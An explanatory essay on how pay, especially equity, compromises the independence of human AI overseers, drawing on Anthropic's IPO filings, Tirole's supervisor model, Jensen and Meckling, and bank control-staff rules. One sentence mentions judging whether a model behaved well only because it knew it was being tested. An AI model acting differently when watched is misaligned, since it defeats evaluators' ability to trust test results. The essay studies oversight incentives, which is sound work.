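# How pay affects the independence of people who oversee AI

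## Who oversees AI and how they are paid

Overseers of AI are people whose jobs include judging whether an AI system is good or safe enough to train further, release or keep running. They range from the labelers who rate a chatbot's answers to the executives who decide whether to release the next model. Most get their income, directly or indirectly, from the companies that build the systems, and those companies usually earn more by releasing a system than by delaying it. Can someone judge an AI system independently when an unfavorable verdict lowers their own income?

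An overseer's judgment is independent if they would reach and report the same conclusion with no money at stake. Money can affect either step. A researcher who owns shares may convince herself that a worrying test result is a fluke, or she may understand what it means and keep quiet. A safe channel for raising concerns helps only if she recognizes the problem.

The sums at issue grew sharply in November 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first sold shares to the public. Its founders had left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to build a company that put safety first. Huamani (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that Anthropic now faces pressure from shareholders for profit. On the first day of trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the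 heart of the company". He compared AI development to a car that could do 200 miles an hour and that Anthropic might choose to drive at 90. Almost everybody at Anthropic who could judge which speed is safe owns shares in the company.

### The people who judge AI systems

Overseers differ enormously in what they can stop, and the company's revenue reaches them by different routes.

| Overseer | What they can stop | How revenue reaches them |
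|---|---|---|
| Labelers, who write, rate or correct AI outputs for training or testing a model | Nothing alone; many low ratings together steer a model away from a kind of answer | The number of tasks on offer |
| Outside red-teamers, who attack or provoke a model to find its dangerous behavior before others do | Nothing directly; a serious finding may persuade the company to delay | Fees and repeat contracts |
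| Outside evaluators, who measure a model's capabilities and risks | A release, if the company or a law makes their approval a condition; otherwise they advise or publish | Contracts, or the access that the company grants |
| Internal safety staff | A release, if company rules give them a veto; otherwise they advise | Salary, bonus and equity |
| Executives | Any training run or release | Salary and, above all, equity |
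| Directors | The executives, whom they can overrule or replace | Fees, often with shares |
| Trustees without shares, as at Anthropic | The board, if they hold the power to elect and remove directors | No direct route |

Labelers' incentives come from whoever accepts their work and decides whether to send more, rather than from a share price. This encourages them to give the ratings that this person seems to want, which may or may not favor the AI company.

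A harsh report does not reduce what contract red-teamers and evaluators are paid for the model they have just tested, but it may lose them the next contract. Evaluators who refuse company money still depend on the company for permission to examine an unreleased model. Embedded evaluators, who come from outside but work inside an AI company with access to its models and staff, need that permission every day. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but would adopt the rest of its plan for slowing frontier development only if the whole industry did.

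Internal safety staff know the most about a model before release. They also tend to hold the same kind of equity as the colleagues who build and sell it. The comparable staff at banks work in control functions, as risk managers, compliance officers and internal auditors who check the business instead of earning revenue.

Toward the top of an AI company, people with more power to stop a system generally also have more money at risk. The chief executive who can cancel a release is likely to own far more shares than the researcher who recommends cancelling it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an exception. Its trustees elect a majority of the board, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as "financially disinterested".

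### How pay becomes a stake

An overseer's stake is the amount they personally gain or lose when the company's revenue or share price changes. An overseer with high pay can have a smaller stake than one with low pay. A salary is a fixed sum that does not change with revenue, though it ends with the job. A bonus is an additional payment, usually yearly, and its effect on an overseer depends on what it rewards. A bonus for launching on time encourages approval, while one for finding faults discourages it and may even lead the overseer to report trivial faults.

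Equity is pay in shares or in rights to shares. A stock option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at the exercise price, which the company sets on the day it grants the option. Exercising the option is worthwhile only when the share price is above the exercise price, and the employee's gain is the difference between the two. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share at a later date at no charge. Both usually vest, which means the employee comes to own the equity on a schedule, normally only by staying at the company.

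Suppose a company grants a safety researcher 4,800 restricted stock units, worth $398,400 at the current share price of $83. A quarter of them vest after one year, and the rest vest over the next three years at 300 per quarter. After eighteen months, she has 1,800 vested shares, worth $149,400, and 3,000 unvested. She then finds a fault that would delay a release. If the delay lowers the share price by 10%, her vested and unvested shares together lose $39,840 in value. If she loses her job over the fault, she forfeits the unvested shares, worth $249,000.

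For ordinary staff, the unvested part of a grant probably matters more than the share price. A researcher's report will seldom move the price by 10%, but her manager's opinion can decide whether she still works there at the next vesting date. For a chief executive, the share price probably matters more, because cancelling a major release may well move it and their holding is very large.

Options can magnify the effect of a price change. If the researcher held options with an exercise price of $70, each would yield $13 at a share price of $83 but only $4.70 after the same one-tenth fall, a loss of 64%. Old options with a very low exercise price gain and lose value almost exactly as shares do.

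Equity in a private company is hard to sell because its shares do not trade on an exchange. Private companies therefore hold occasional tender offers, in which the company or an investor offers to buy staff shares at a set price. The company usually decides when these happen and who may take part, which gives it more power over its staff. An initial public offering, or IPO, lets the public buy shares, but insiders normally sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period. Until the lock-up expires, they remain exposed to changes in the share price.

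Some forms of pay counteract the incentive to raise the share price. An employee earns deferred pay now but receives it years later, and the company can reduce or cancel it in between. Unvested equity usually depends on staying at the company, while deferred pay can also depend on the employee's conduct or on how a system behaved after its release. A clawback lets the company take back pay it has already delivered. It is harder to use than deferred pay because the employee may have spent the money and may go to court to keep it. Inside debt is money the company owes a manager, such as a pension. Its value doesn't rise with the share price, but the manager could lose it if the company fails, so it should encourage caution, at least about risks that could bankrupt the company.

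### What Anthropic's founders and staff hold

Anthropic's listing makes it unusually clear what overseers at a leading AI company own. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had closed an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that the shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed that day at $97.17. They closed the next day at about $88.

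Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds between 231 million and 244 million shares, according to Gerut (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. Each founder's shares are worth roughly $19 billion to $20 billion at the offer price. Anthropic says in its filing that it pays all seven equally. A pay consultant told Gerut that such equality is unusual among founders and tends to lessen as pay becomes more closely linked to positions.

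Each one-dollar fall in the share price reduces the value of each founder's holding by at least $231 million. Between the opening trade and the close of the second day, each holding lost more than $5 billion in value. The founders have made a pledge, which is not legally binding, to give away 80% of their shares. If they keep it, the remaining 20% would still be worth far more than anything they earn as employees.

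The founders' salaries are small compared with their shareholdings. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, each received $654,167 in 2025, and in July 2026 the company raised their annual salaries to $1.4 million. A founder's holding changes in value by that amount when the share price moves about six-tenths of a cent. In February 2026 the company also gave each of them about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million restricted stock units, then another 537,000 units in July. The units vest quarterly over several years after the IPO, as long as the Amodeis stay. At $83 a share, each sibling's units are worth about $244 million, not counting the options.

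Published figures for Dario Amodei's 2025 pay differ because some omit "other compensation". KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, a Reuters story, includes it, while Gerut's account of salary plus about $13 million in stock and options implies less than $14 million. *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026) takes the full total from the prospectus: $17,958,298, including $4,010,641 of other compensation. Without that item and his salary, about $13.3 million in equity remains, which matches Gerut's figure. Most of the other compensation was the $2,745,874 that Anthropic spent on his security. Daniela Amodei's reported total was lower, at $16.4 million, although the siblings receive equal pay. His protection and private flights cost about $1.5 million more than her protection, which accounts for almost all of the difference.

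Neither total is much use for judging independence. Spending on bodyguards is not income that a bad verdict would put at risk, and the $13.3 million is the value that the company assigned to the 2025 awards for its accounts. Gerut calculated that the same awards would be worth about $330 million, some 25 times as much, if the market valued Anthropic at $2 trillion. The shares have traded well below that level since their opening surge, but even at half that valuation the awards would be worth about 12 times the reported amount.

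The same gap between pay and stake exists among staff. According to Cameron's reading of the filing, Anthropic employees held around 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91 and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards. At $83 a share, these would be worth about $235 billion. In *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, Compton (2026) gives a similar figure of $232 billion for the combined windfall. That would average more than $40 million across some 5,300 employees, but early staff hold far more than recent hires. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million, but it comes from a model, not payroll records. The totals also don't separate safety researchers from other staff.

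Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has offered base salaries above $400,000. An employee with that salary and $10 million in shares would lose about a year's salary if the share price fell 4%. The price fell 9% between the close of the first day of trading and the close of the second. Fortune also reported that, before the listing, Anthropic worried about how sudden wealth would affect its staff's commitment to the mission.

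Most of this wealth remains tied to the company for now. *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite* (Dina, 2026) reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day. That early release covered up to 315 million shares belonging to non-founder directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Further batches, including investors' shares, can be sold from December 15 and from three dates in January and early February. A much larger batch of 1.7 billion shares follows the annual results, and the rest become available over the following year. Most of the wealth of an Anthropic evaluator who rules on a new model in December 2026 will therefore probably still depend on the share price.

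Anthropic's founders jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters but no claim on profits. They could give away all their ordinary shares and keep that vote, so an overseer's financial stake in the company can be reduced without reducing the overseer's power.

### Musk's milestones and Altman's missing shares

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops AI, paid him $54,080 as chief executive in 2025. Before its IPO in June 2026, it promised him 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards, which Gerut values at $650 billion to $700 billion if he meets every goal. Both awards depend on the company's market value, and one also requires data centers in space. The other requires a market value of $7.5 trillion and a colony of a million people on Mars, according to the Reuters report.

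An Anthropic founder's restricted stock units vest over time and are worth something at any share price above zero, whereas Musk's awards deliver nothing until the company reaches its targets. Someone with awards like Musk's has little to lose from a gamble that fails and leaves the company far below its targets, but a great deal to lose from a delay that leaves it just short. Musk may not weigh decisions about AI this way, since he was already the world's richest person.

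Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has no equity in the company. In *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, Dina (2026) recounts an interview in which Altman discussed this and promised to put OpenAI's mission before its share price. He said that if the price drops, "then it falls". Having no shares removes one reason to favor a release but leaves others, such as keeping the job and beating a rival.

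OpenAI's staff holdings are much harder to establish. Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety and alignment concerns, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026). The company therefore has no public prospectus like Anthropic's to show what staff own, and its shares have no daily market price. Employees still depend on tender offers, or on private sales that the company allows, to turn shares into cash. More is known about the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. It had equity and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026). The shares belong to the charity, not its directors. But the charity's capacity to give grants rises and falls with OpenAI's value, so directors with no personal stake may still feel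 a conflict on its behalf.

### The principal-agent problem and four ways to pay

Paying people to oversee AI involves a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. The usual remedy is to make the agent's pay depend on the result the principal wants, which is why shareholders give managers shares. With overseers of AI, it is unclear who the principal is, because investors want returns and the public wants dangerous systems held back. Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct materially affects and against its stated public purpose. A share price measures the stockholders' interests directly, but it reflects the other considerations only to the extent that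 harm to other people eventually costs the company money. The work is also hard to observe, because when a model passes its safety review and nothing goes wrong, outsiders cannot tell whether the review was careful.

People disagree about how to pay AI overseers without compromising their independence. Some say companies should pay them in cash that does not vary with revenue or the share price, so that they don't lose money by reaching an unfavorable verdict. Defenders of share ownership reply that people who own part of a company have reason to protect it from a ruinous accident, and that barring overseers from owning shares would drive good people away from the work. Others want companies to hold back part of overseers' pay for years and cancel it if a system they approved turns out to be unsafe. The strictest position is that no form of company pay leaves overseers independent enough,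 and that money for oversight should come from governments, donors or a common fund that the company under review does not control.

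## The case for paying overseers in cash

The proposal to pay AI risk evaluators in cash dates from 2024. Equity makes up a large part of the pay of almost everyone at AI companies, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so evaluators stand to lose huge sums if they raise the alarm. Companies could avoid this conflict of interest by paying them in cash. Supporters see the change as a basic precaution. Nobody knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, but rewriting a pay contract is easy compared with most safety research.

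The argument came up again in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving a grant-making organization to help design Claude's character, even though he thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. A reader asked in the comments why he was comfortable taking equity when an unfavorable evaluation could cost him so much. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, because equity could bias him and tempt him to put shareholders ahead of the world. He decided to accept it for the time being, partly because of what he could donate, and to give it up later if his role or the situation called for that.

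Carlsmith also separated four policies that are easy to confuse. A company could give nobody equity, replace equity with cash for safety staff alone while keeping their total pay equal to their colleagues', pay safety staff less than other staff, or leave contracts alone and expect safety staff to turn down their equity as a matter of conscience. Lower pay would push able researchers toward building more capable models, especially those who care somewhat about safety and also about money. The 2024 proposal keeps total pay equal and changes only its form, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

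### Tirole's model of a supervisor who can keep quiet

Economic theory offers some support for fixed pay. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1986, adds a third person to the principal-agent problem. In its main example, a factory owner (the principal) employs a worker (the agent) and a production engineer (the supervisor). The worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the owner sees only that the pieces arrive. The engineer checks a sample and reports the number of faulty pieces to the owner, but he can understate it.

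If everyone can see every payment, the owner does best to pay the engineer a constant income, whatever he reports and however the pieces turn out. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the owner can use his reports to decide how much to pay the worker. An honest supervisor costs the owner no more than the going wage. This result favors cash because a fixed salary is the closest a company can come to offering a constant income.

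Now suppose the worker can secretly reward the engineer. If a bad report would cost the worker a $500 bonus, he will give up to $500 for a clean one, and an engineer on a constant income gains by accepting any amount. Tirole calls these rewards hidden transfers and expects most of them to be favors rather than money. In the factory example, they make supervision worthless because the owner has nothing to check the report against and so learns nothing from it. He would save money by not hiring an engineer.

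In the 1986 version, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. To get him to report a fault, the owner must reward him with at least as much as his silence is worth to the worker, which is $500 here.

Tirole's model takes the supervisor's effort as given, so a constant income removes the engineer's reason to lie but gives him no reason to look hard for faults. Tirole also notes an exception: hidden transfers do no damage if the supervisor doesn't mind risk and owns the net earnings of the whole operation, because he then loses money when the work is bad. This exception supports giving overseers shares when the harm from bad work reduces the owner's earnings, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who own no part of the company.

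### What an honest report costs

Tirole's condition can serve as a rough guide to an AI overseer's position. The version below is an illustration, not a result from his paper. The public, or a board acting for it, takes the place of the factory owner, the company's managers take the place of the worker, and an evaluator takes the place of the engineer. Managers don't have to bribe the evaluator in secret, because her shares already reward her for silence. Suppose that she has found a fault. If money and career are all that hold her back, she will report it only when

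*r* ≥ *dE* + *c*

Here *r* is the personal benefit of an honest report, in dollars. It includes a clear conscience, a reputation for care and any bonus for finding faults. *E* is the value of her shares, *d* is the fraction by which she expects her report to lower the share price, and *c* is the expected cost to her career.

Suppose an evaluator who has found a fault holds $3 million in shares. She thinks there is a 40% chance that reporting it will delay a release, and that a delay would lower the share price by 10%. The expected fall, *d*, is 4%, so her expected loss, *dE*, is $120,000. If an honest report is worth $100,000 to her, she would report the fault if she held no shares, but with them she stays silent even when reporting carries no risk to her career.

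If the share price fell 4% from the $83 offer price, an Anthropic founder with 240 million shares would lose about $800 million, more than 6,600 times the evaluator's loss. Even a founder who keeps the pledge to give away 80% would personally lose about $160 million, and no board is going to offer a bonus of that size for reporting bad news.

An overseer's authority also affects *d*. If managers routinely ignore an evaluator's reports, those reports won't move the share price, and her shares give her little reason to hold back. If she can veto a release, *d* may be several times larger. So the case for cash gets stronger as companies give their evaluators more power. (*d* can also be negative, when a report saves the company from an accident that would have cost shareholders more than the delay. Defenders of share ownership rely on this possibility.)

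A company could instead try to raise *r*. One suggestion in the 2024 debate was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then award them a huge prize. Critics replied that this would exclude competent people with no other income, and that an evaluator short of money is easy to influence. A prize could also lead to false alarms, because an evaluator hoping to win it can exaggerate an ambiguous test result, whereas Tirole's supervisor cannot forge evidence. Fixed cash pay leaves *r* unchanged and removes *dE*, so it doesn't reward alarm for its own sake.

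### What cash leaves in place

With no shares, the condition becomes *r* ≥ *c*. One commenter on Carlsmith's post estimated that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. An evaluator who gets all of that in cash and would need a year to find an equally good job would lose about $550,000 if dismissed. If she thinks a harsh report carries a 10% risk of dismissal, *c* is $55,000. At 22%, *c* is $121,000, slightly more than the stake that paying her in cash was meant to remove.

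A few visible dismissals may therefore undo the benefit of cash pay. Three people whom OpenAI fired in 2026 say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, though OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The remaining staff don't know who is right, but they may still revise their estimates of *c*.

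In one respect, overseers paid in cash have less to lose if they lose their jobs. The researcher in the earlier example would forfeit $249,000 in unvested shares, while nobody forfeits salary they have already been paid. But a company that pays its evaluators far more than they could earn elsewhere gives them more to lose, whatever form the pay takes. Carlsmith also acknowledged that people without equity may still avoid making trouble to protect a salary.

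That salary also comes out of revenue, or out of money from investors who expect revenue. This hardly matters for most verdicts. A one-month delay may lower the share price on the day of the announcement, but it won't change what an evaluator earns that year. If she recommends that the company stop developing frontier models altogether, however, it might have to dismiss much of its staff, including her. So cash pay should work well for routine decisions, but less well for the rare ones with the most at stake.

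Paying evaluators in cash also doesn't change the incentives of the executives who receive their reports. If evaluators warn of a danger and executives with billions of dollars in shares overrule them, the evaluators' independence has achieved little. One participant in the 2024 debate thought a key question was how much of the problem lay with evaluators and how much with companies that might not heed a warning. The same person raised the objection that a warning is more convincing when someone loses money by giving it, but still concluded that companies should pay risk evaluators in cash.

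Overseers who give up their shares lose the hope of getting rich from them, but may still favor a release because the company's success would fund causes they support. An Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's post had pledged half their equity to charity and expected colleagues to donate far larger sums to similar causes. The employee estimated that they would keep 99% of their altruistic incentive to want Anthropic to succeed commercially even if they held no shares. That figure is a personal guess, and others may not think this way.

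### How banks pay the people who check them

Banks have already tried to separate overseers' pay from the business they oversee. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities soon renamed the Financial Stability Board (FSB), drew up nine principles for pay at large financial firms. The third principle in *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) requires firms to give financial and risk control staff appropriate authority and to pay them "in a manner that is independent of the business areas they oversee".

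The case for paying AI overseers in cash is close to the reasoning about pay for control staff at financial firms. A risk manager whose bonus depends on a trading desk's profits this year has a reason to accept a flattering valuation of the desk's positions. The Financial Stability Forum warned that control staff's independence would be compromised if short-term measures had an important effect on their pay. It also said that people in the business areas should not influence what control staff earn. At an AI company, this would mean that the head of a product team had no say in the bonus of the evaluator testing that team's model.

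Under the same principle, control staff should earn enough to reflect their importance. If they earn too little, the bank may not hire good enough people, and those it does hire may lack authority. This supports the version of the cash proposal in which safety staff earn as much as their colleagues.

The bank rules do not require cash, however. Another of the 2009 principles links a bank's total bonus pool to the performance of the whole firm, so a risk manager may still earn more in a profitable year. The FSB's more detailed standards of September 2009 allow firms to pay part of a bonus in shares, which the employee must keep for a time, and part in deferred cash. The FSB's *Compensation Practices*, a summary of the rules, says they are meant to align employees' incentives with the firm's long-term profitability. The cash proposal is instead meant to protect the public from a model that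 might be profitable and dangerous.

A large bank has many business areas, so regulators can separate one from the rest. A risk manager who blocks one desk's trade has little effect on the group's profits, so a few shares in the group give her little reason to approve it. But an AI company may depend on a handful of models for most of its revenue, so an evaluator who rules on the most important one is ruling on something close to the whole business. Applying the bank principle to her probably means giving her no company shares, which is stricter than what it requires at banks.

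Regulators made the rules international because they doubted that banks would change on their own. The Financial Stability Forum reported surveys in which more than 80% of market participants thought that pay had contributed to the build-up of risk. But participants were pessimistic about reform unless the whole industry adopted it, since a bank that acted alone could lose staff to rivals. In its *Commission Recommendation of 30 April 2009* (2009), the European Commission also blamed pay that rewarded short-term profit and worked against sound risk management. The European Union and the United Kingdom have since written their own versions of the control-staff principle into their bank rules. Whether paying risk officers differently made banks safer is a separate, empirical question. AI companies compete for staff at least as fiercely as banks do, so a company that switched to cash on its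 own could also lose staff to rivals.

### The cost, and who would count as an evaluator

Equity lets a young company hire people it could not afford to pay in cash. A skeptic in the 2024 debate estimated that large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. On those figures, replacing the equity with cash for a thousand such employees would cost roughly $600 million a year.

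Supporters replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks. If 50 of the thousand did, the bill would be about $30 million. They also thought OpenAI could raise the full $600 million if it wanted to. The companies have since grown a great deal. Investors paid about $93.5 billion for the shares in Anthropic's November 2026 offering. Some of that money may have gone to existing shareholders, but a shortage of cash is no longer a good explanation for paying evaluators in equity.

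The share growth that evaluators would give up is the harder cost to cover. Investors in Anthropic's private funding round in May and June 2026 paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. By November the offer price was 41% higher. An evaluator who took $600,000 in cash instead of shares at the earlier price would have missed a gain of about $245,000 in roughly half a year. To make cash as attractive as shares, a company would have to pay somewhat more than the shares are worth on the day of the grant. The premium need not match the gains of the past few years, because the shares could also have fallen and many people would accept a smaller sum that was certain.

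The low cost estimates depend on defining evaluators narrowly. In the 2024 debate, supporters had in mind mainly company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers. One participant would have preferred that no technical, policy or strategy employee hold equity, so that more people could look at the risks without a financial stake, but recognized that this might be too expensive. Roles can also be hard to classify. Carlsmith was hired to help shape Claude's character, not to approve releases, but he observed that people who work inside an AI company, particularly those with influence over its safety decisions, can affect how it trades safety against the value of its equity.

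A narrow definition of evaluator also tends to miss the largest stakes. If a company pays its 50 red-teamers in cash but lets its executives keep their shares, it removes 50 stakes of perhaps a few million dollars each and leaves several worth billions. The two groups overlap at Anthropic, where Chris Olah, the founder who leads research into how models work internally, has about 243 million shares, by Lichtenberg's count. A better definition would probably include anyone whose judgment can delay or stop a release, including the chief executive.

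A company would then have to write down who makes each decision and whose advice counts. Some participants in the debate thought this worth doing anyway, but one noted that it would make people more reluctant to move into or out of evaluation jobs. An engineer who expects to return to product work in a year, with a new grant of equity, already has some reason to care about the share price. A waiting period between an evaluation job and the next grant would weaken that incentive but make the job less attractive.

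### Shares that overseers already hold

An evaluator who switches to cash pay next month still holds the $3 million in shares she has already earned. The most direct remedy is to sell them. Staff could sell some of their shares even before Anthropic's listing. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, reported in June that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion. But Anthropic's lock-up now restricts how fast staff can sell, and OpenAI's employees still need a tender offer or the company's permission. A company that didn't want its evaluators to hold shares could let them sell before other staff.

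The company could replace an overseer's unvested shares with a fixed sum, payable on the original vesting dates. Ideally, it would set the sum before she starts the job, so that she has no reason to want a high share price on the day of the conversion. The sum would be a form of inside debt, so she would lose money if the company failed, but not if its share price fell by 4%.

Giving shares away removes less of the conflict of interest than it seems to. According to the Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's post, the company matches donations three to one for relatively early staff, on up to half of their equity. Suppose an evaluator pledges half of her $3 million in shares and the company also contributes in shares. A 4% fall in the price would then cost her $60,000 and her chosen charities $240,000. Her own stake would be half as large, but she would also have the charities' larger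 stake to consider. Selling the donated shares soon after the donation would end the charities' exposure to their price, but a pledge to donate later would not.

Shares in other companies raise the same question more mildly, because an evaluator can affect her own company's share price much more than any other company's. Carlsmith already owned public stocks whose value tends to move with the AI industry. The reader who questioned him thought that people with influence over risk decisions should ideally sell those as well, but conceded that AI is now hard to separate from the rest of the stock market.

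Shares owned by an overseer's spouse are harder to deal with. Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. In 2024, after he announced that he had left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Adam Scholl asked him whether he worried about how much money he would lose if AI development paused, and whether he had considered converting equity into cash. Karnofsky answered that the equity and the decision were his wife's, and that her shares carried important voting rights. He also said he could not claim to be impartial while married to the president of an AI company, whether or not she owned any of it. The voting argument is weaker now that Anthropic's founders hold their majority vote through a separate share, but the argument about impartiality still applies. By September 2026, Karnofsky also held about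 264,500 Anthropic options and restricted stock units of his own, as Lichtenberg reported from the company's filing. Paying only one member of such a household in cash would leave almost all of its stake in place.

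## The case for letting overseers own shares

Fixed pay gives an overseer no financial reason to look hard for faults. Defenders of share ownership think shares provide one, because owners lose their money if an accident ruins the company. They can draw on *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), which compares a manager who owns a whole company with one who has sold part of it. If the sole owner spends a dollar of the company's money on a grander office, he is a dollar poorer. Once he has sold 5% of the shares, the same dollar costs him only 95 cents, so he will spend a little more on his own comfort. As his share shrinks, his waste costs him less, and the other owners have more to gain from watching him.

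A manager who owns little of a company has less reason to look for profitable ventures or learn about new technologies. Jensen and Meckling thought this lost effort was likely to matter more than company money spent on grand offices. An evaluator is in a similar position because careful testing is tedious and other people can't easily tell whether she has done it well.

Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that chief executives gained or lost $3.25 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained or lost, counting pay, options, shares and the risk of dismissal. Share ownership gave stronger incentives than pay or the threat of dismissal, even though most chief executives owned a very small fraction of their companies. By that standard, Anthropic's founders have strong incentives. Each owns about 1.4% of the company and so gains or loses about $14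 for every $1,000 that shareholders do, while an evaluator with $3 million in shares gains or loses about a fifth of a cent.

For ordinary staff, then, the ownership argument is weak. Suppose an accident would halve the value of a $1.5 trillion company, and an extra week of testing would cut the chance of that accident by a tenth of a percentage point. The shareholders together would gain $750 million in expected value, but the evaluator would gain $1,500, much less than a week's salary at a leading AI company. If she does the extra testing, her motive is probably professional pride more than her shares.

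### Shareholder value and public safety

An overseer who cares about the company's value as much as its owners do may still not protect the public. Jensen and Meckling assumed that outside shareholders care about a company only for its effect on their wealth, so harm to the public that costs the company nothing wouldn't matter to those shareholders.

Suppose that delaying a model would lower the value of the same company by 4%, or $60 billion, and that an accident after release would halve it. A shareholder should prefer the delay only if the chance of an accident is above 8%. If the accident would also do $6.75 trillion of damage to everyone else, the public should prefer the delay at any chance above 0.8%, leaving aside what customers lose by waiting. When the risk is 3%, an overseer who thinks like an owner will approve a model that the public would want to stop. Shareholders can't lose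 more than their shares are worth, so even if the accident would wipe out the company, they should still accept any risk below 4%.

Owning shares gives overseers a stronger incentive to catch some faults than others. A model that leaks customers' data or gives unreliable answers hurts the company about as directly as it hurts anyone, so an overseer who owns shares has good reason to want it fixed. The incentive is weakest for rare disasters that fall mainly on outsiders. Anthropic's legal duty to outsiders as a public benefit corporation doesn't change what its shares are worth to an employee who sells them.

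The theory also implies that owning shares can discourage a manager from acting on conscience, which is a problem for defenders of share ownership. Jensen and Meckling count charitable contributions among the ways managers spend company money for their own satisfaction. A manager who delays a model out of conscience, for longer than the shareholders' interests justify, is doing much the same thing. The more of the company he owns, the more money he loses by the delay. A founder with 1.4% loses 1.4 cents for every dollar the delay costs the company, while a sole owner would lose the whole dollar.

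A high share price is not always good for the company. Jensen, Murphy and Wruck warned that managers who manipulate earnings to meet analysts' forecasts erode their organizations' integrity and destroy value. An Anthropic evaluator who plans to sell her shares as the lock-up eases in spring 2027 has a financial reason to care about the price that spring, but little to care about an accident in 2029.

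### Warnings that cost money

Owning shares could also make an overseer's warning more believable. An evaluator who asks for a delay that will lower the value of her own shares presumably thinks the danger is real. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that is persuasive because few people would take the loss unless they meant it. If she held no shares, a skeptical colleague could suspect her of being too cautious at other people's expense.

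The effect on listeners depends on how often each kind of evaluator warns. In the invented example below, half of all models are dangerous. Warnings cost the evaluator with shares money, so she raises fewer false alarms but also keeps quiet about more of the real dangers.

| | Paid in cash | Paid partly in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Warns about a dangerous model | 90% of the time | 60% of the time |
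| Warns about a safe model | 30% of the time | 5% of the time |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 75% | 92% |
| Chance of danger after an all-clear | 13% | 30% |

With these numbers, owning shares makes an overseer's warnings more convincing and their all-clears less so. A company relies on an all-clear when it releases a model, so the loss of trust in all-clears probably does more harm than the more convincing warnings do good. The result would be different if shares discouraged false alarms without discouraging true ones, but it is hard to see why they would.

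A costly signal also works only if listeners agree about what the speaker stands to lose. One commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith's post about his move, thought the argument held inside a company but not outside it. An employee can tell colleagues that they should accept a delay even though it will hurt everyone's equity, including her own. Outsiders struggle to work out what is good for the company, and many believe that talk of extinction helps sales. The commenter thought that people who address the public should be as visibly free of financial conflicts as possible. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 before any of his equity there had vested, stressed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation.

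An Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's post had considered giving up all their equity for a similar reason. The employee didn't expect this to improve their own judgment much, but thought it might be useful in a crisis to have someone on staff who was clearly free of this bias. A company could try to get both benefits by giving shares to only some evaluators. Colleagues would then take a warning more seriously if it came from a shareholder, and the public would trust an all-clear more if it came from an evaluator without shares.

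Paying evaluators in shares, like everyone else, may also help colleagues see them as part of the team rather than as members of a rival safety faction. Colleagues may then accept an evaluator's decision that costs the company a lot of money. One participant in the 2024 debate, who still favored cash, considered this and the costly signal argument the strongest objections to it.

Another participant replied that the argument was backwards. An evaluator should estimate the risk objectively, and the company should then do what it had already said it would do at that level of risk. If the outcome depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, or how much money she has sacrificed, the company's risk management is broken. The first participant agreed but didn't expect AI companies to have a working process, and thought that even a well-run company would find it tricky to decide its responses in advance.

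The reply is more persuasive where a company can measure a danger and set a limit. If a model must not complete a certain attack on a computer network, it doesn't matter whether the person who ran the test owns shares. But many verdicts depend more on interpretation, such as whether a model behaved well because it knew it was being tested. Colleagues' trust matters in those cases, but there are better ways to build it than giving evaluators shares. A company could give them senior titles, seat them with the engineers and let them present their findings to the board. The loyalty that makes colleagues listen to an evaluator may also make her reluctant to disappoint them.

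### Hiring, and the freedom to resign

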